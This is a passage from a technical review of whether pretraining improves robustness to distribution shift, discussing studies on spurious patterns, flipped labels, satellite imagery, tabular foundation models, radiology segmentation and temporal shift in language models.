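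The number of examples in the task data that break the misleading pattern may account for most of the apparent disagreement. When half the training images have a random tint, the data contain plenty of evidence against the misleading colour, even for a model trained from scratch, so pretraining helps little. Pretraining matters more when one example in several hundred breaks the pattern, because only a pretrained model can learn from so few exceptions.

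When the task data contain no exceptions to the misleading pattern, that pattern and the right rule fit the data equally well. In the logistic regression model, the starting weights would then determine which one the classifier follows. Pretraining could help, but only if the pretrained model already favors the right rule. Of Warstadt and colleagues' RoBERTa models, only the one with by far the most pretraining text showed much sign of this. This condition would explain why BERT's accuracy on HANS fell to chance once the exceptions were gone from the task data, while CLIP could cope with upside-down photographs absent from its fine-tuning data.

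More pretraining data could therefore help against a bias by reducing the number of exceptions a model needs and by changing which rule it tends to learn. Neither effect helps much if the task data strongly and consistently support the wrong rule.

### Wrong labels in the task data

Pretraining also does not reliably protect models against mislabelled training examples. In *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness*, Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral (2022) tested ten models of the kinds that Hendrycks and colleagues compared in 2020. They flipped some of the labels in the SST-2 and IMDb training data, marking positive film reviews as negative and vice versa, and left the evaluation data unchanged. The table shows accuracies in percent for eight of the models.

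| Model | Correct labels | 30% of labels flipped |
|---|---|---|
| BERT Base | 91.4 | 80.4 |
| BERT Large | 93.7 | 88.0 |
| RoBERTa Large | 94.9 | 88.7 |
| GloVe + LSTM | 85.9 | 81.7 |
| word2vec + LSTM | 86.3 | 82.9 |
| GloVe + ConvNet | 90.8 | 72.9 |
| word2vec, vectors summed | 80.8 | 80.5 |
| Bag of words | 85.6 | 64.7 |

The Transformers lost more accuracy than the LSTMs, but much less than the ConvNet or the bag of words. Mishra and colleagues conclude that pretrained Transformers are less robust to noisy data than traditional models. In their summary, they report that accuracy fell from 94.3% to 80.4% for Transformers and from 86.3% to 82.9% for LSTMs. But 80.4% is BERT Base's score alone, and the three Transformers averaged 85.7%. BERT Large and RoBERTa were still the most accurate models with 30% of the labels flipped.

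The ranking also depends on an unusual measure of robustness, which divides each change in the share of flipped labels by the resulting change in accuracy. This ratio becomes very large when accuracy barely changes, which is why summed word2vec vectors ranked as most robust, although RoBERTa was 8 points more accurate with noisy labels. BERT Base also scored higher than RoBERTa on this measure, which Mishra and colleagues take as a sign that larger and more varied pretraining data do not necessarily help. At 30% noise, however, BERT Base lost 11 points of accuracy and RoBERTa lost about 6.

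The evidence supports only a narrower finding, that BERT-type models lose some of their advantage over LSTMs when the training labels are unreliable. Unreliable labels aren't a distribution shift in the usual sense, because the reviews themselves don't change. But the finding fits the idea that fine-tuning can overwrite what pretraining provides, since a model that learns its task data well will also learn the mistakes in the labels.

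### Satellite images

Pretraining has repeatedly done little for robustness to natural shifts in satellite images. In FMoW, where the task is to classify the type of place in an image, models train on images from 2002 to about 2012 and are tested on images from 2016 onwards. Each model's score is its accuracy in the region of the world where it does worst. Miller and colleagues found that pretrained models followed the same trend as other models on FMoW, unlike on iWildCam.

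They conjecture that viewpoint explains the difference, but they did not test this. ImageNet shows objects from many angles, which could prepare a network for the unfamiliar camera positions in iWildCam. That variety would be of little use for satellite images, which are always taken from directly above.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues did get some effective robustness on FMoW from a fine-tuned CLIP model. They combined it with a correction for bias that retrains only the last layer and gives every region equal weight. Each method helped on its own, the combination helped most, and the two methods mostly corrected different images. This agrees with their view that pretraining and corrections for bias address different failures. Miller and colleagues' result may therefore be specific to ImageNet pretraining.

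Pretraining on satellite images has not made models much more robust to shifts in those images so far, even though it exposes them to the right kind of picture. In *EarthShift* (2026), Doerksen and Kerner tested eight models pretrained for such images on 11 tasks with five types of shift, including new places, periods and sensors. The models did around 20% worse out of distribution, regardless of their architecture, size, pretraining method or fine-tuning method. They were about as robust as general image models, and even fully supervised ones.

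*GeoCrossBench*, which tests models on satellites that record different bands of light, similarly reports that the best existing satellite models do not outperform the general-purpose DINOv3. A model that the benchmark's developers designed to handle changing bands did better, so the method may matter here.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) compared satellite and ImageNet pretraining under artificial cloud, sensor noise and motion blur. They kept 16 image networks fixed and trained a simple classifier on top of each. On clear images, the satellite models averaged 84.7% accuracy and the ImageNet models 83.9%. Under moderately heavy cloud, average accuracy across all 16 networks fell to 34%, and the satellite models were no more stable than the others.

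The satellite models were also more overconfident. The usual measure is calibration error, the average difference between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. On two datasets where every network received the same three colour channels, the error under cloud was 0.44 for satellite models and 0.25 for general ones, although the two were almost equal on clear images. The satellite models' internal representations changed less when clouds covered the scene, but they lost just as much information about what was below. Lehmann and colleagues suspect that pretraining taught these networks to ignore such disturbances, so their confidence stayed high even when clouds hid the evidence. The corruptions were synthetic, and fine-tuning the whole network might give different results.

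Broader coverage of the globe doesn't necessarily help either. In *Pretrain Where?*, Kaur, Purohit and colleagues (2026) pretrained models on satellite images from single continents and from the whole world. The European set gave the best results on both global and local tasks, ahead of the global set and the sets from the continents being tested. These results measure performance rather than effective robustness, but they are some evidence against the view that a pretraining set needs geographic diversity.

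### Spreadsheets

Pretraining can contribute little when it carries no information about a shift, as shown by models for tabular data, such as medical or financial records. These models are pretrained on huge numbers of tables, many of them artificial. An engineer then gives the model the task's training rows as part of the input, and the model predicts the missing column without changing its parameters.

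Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested nine tabular foundation models on three tasks. The models predicted loan repayment in a population with a different repayment rate than in the training data, high blood lead levels in children from households at a different poverty level, and voting in the American South using training data from the rest of the country. The researchers scored the models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one.

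The drop in AUC from in-distribution (ID) to out-of-distribution (OOD) data depended mainly on the task, ranging from 0.003 for voting to 0.060 for lead. The average drop was 0.019 for models the researchers classed as pretrained on real tables, 0.015 for a mixed type and 0.012 for models pretrained on synthetic tables. The "real" group had somewhat higher OOD scores, but only because its ID scores were higher.

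The grouping is doubtful, because Loza and colleagues count Google's TabFM as pretrained on real data while describing its training tables as synthetic. Some of the differences could also be due to chance. The ID test for loans has only 278 rows, which leaves an uncertainty of about 0.03 in each AUC. All nine models are pretrained, so the study compares pretraining sets with each other and doesn't show what would happen without pretraining.

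Still, the lead task is a useful test of Cohen-Wang and colleagues' rule. Models must extrapolate to households at poverty levels absent from the task data, and no type of pretraining gave a clear advantage. Artificial tables contain nothing about poverty or lead, so pretraining on them provides no basis for extrapolating in one direction rather than another.

### Medical scans

Results in radiology are more favourable. *nnFoundation*, the model pretrained on 2.1 million 3D scans, was better at outlining organs or diseased tissue in seven comparisons where the test scans came from a different dataset, often from other hospitals, machines and patients. The score was the Dice coefficient, which measures overlap with an expert's outline on a scale from 0 to 100.

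| Model | Average OOD score | Share of ID score retained |
|---|---|---|
| No pretraining | 70.4 | 87.4% |
| *nnFoundation*, convolutional version | 74.9 | 88.8% |
| Merlin, an earlier pretrained model | 70.5 | 86.7% |
| CURIA, an earlier pretrained model | 62.7 | 87.5% |

The gain of 4.5 points over training from scratch is substantial for a hospital that wants to use the model, but most of it reflects higher accuracy in general. The pretrained model scored 84.4 in distribution, and the retention figure implies about 80.6 for the model without pretraining, so the generalization gap shrank only from roughly 10.2 to 9.5 points. Without a baseline trend, we can't tell whether even that difference is effective robustness.

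Pretraining alone didn't guarantee the gain, since Merlin was no better than a model trained from scratch and CURIA was much worse. Hospitals and companies that tested *nnFoundation* on their own data also reported benefits, mostly when they had few labelled scans. A collection from 125 sources should include variation between scanners and hospitals, so the pretraining data was probably relevant to this shift.

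### Language models and shifts over time

Large language models train on so much text that it is hard to find anything outside their pretraining data, but fine-tuning can still make them sensitive to distribution shift. Seegmiller and Preum (*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, 2026) used a million conversations that users of OpenAI's models had agreed to share. They fine-tuned three pretrained models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on requests from one period, group of users or region. They then compared each model with a copy fine-tuned on data that included the new period, or came from the new group or region.

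GPT-4o judged which of the two models gave the better answer to each new request. Over 192 such shifts, the model trained on the old data lost 73% of the comparisons on average, and 88% when the shift was to a different group of users. Two equally good models would each lose at most half. A model can lose a comparison by a small margin, so losing 73% of them doesn't mean that accuracy fell by 73%. The results show that fine-tuning on the right users' requests consistently helped, even after general pretraining. Seegmiller and Preum tested no models without pretraining, so the study doesn't measure how much worse the losses might have been without it.

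The size of the shift also matters here. In *Evaluating Multi-Dimensional Generalization of Large Language Models in Temporal Extraction Tasks* (2026), the model setup that did better on the original data usually also did better on versions of the task where only the vocabulary changed, but this was much less likely after a strong change of domain.

Changes over time pose a special difficulty, because no pretraining set can include text from the future. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) had already named them, along with misleading correlations, as shifts that pretraining might not fix. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) measures the effect by pretraining language models on text from different years. For a model trained on year s and tested on year t, the measure is the excess loss

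ΔL(s, t) = L(s, t) − L(t, t),

which subtracts the loss of a model trained on the test year itself and so allows for the fact that some years' text is harder to predict. Excess loss was lowest between neighbouring years and grew with the distance between them. It grew faster when a model had to predict later text than when it had to predict earlier text.
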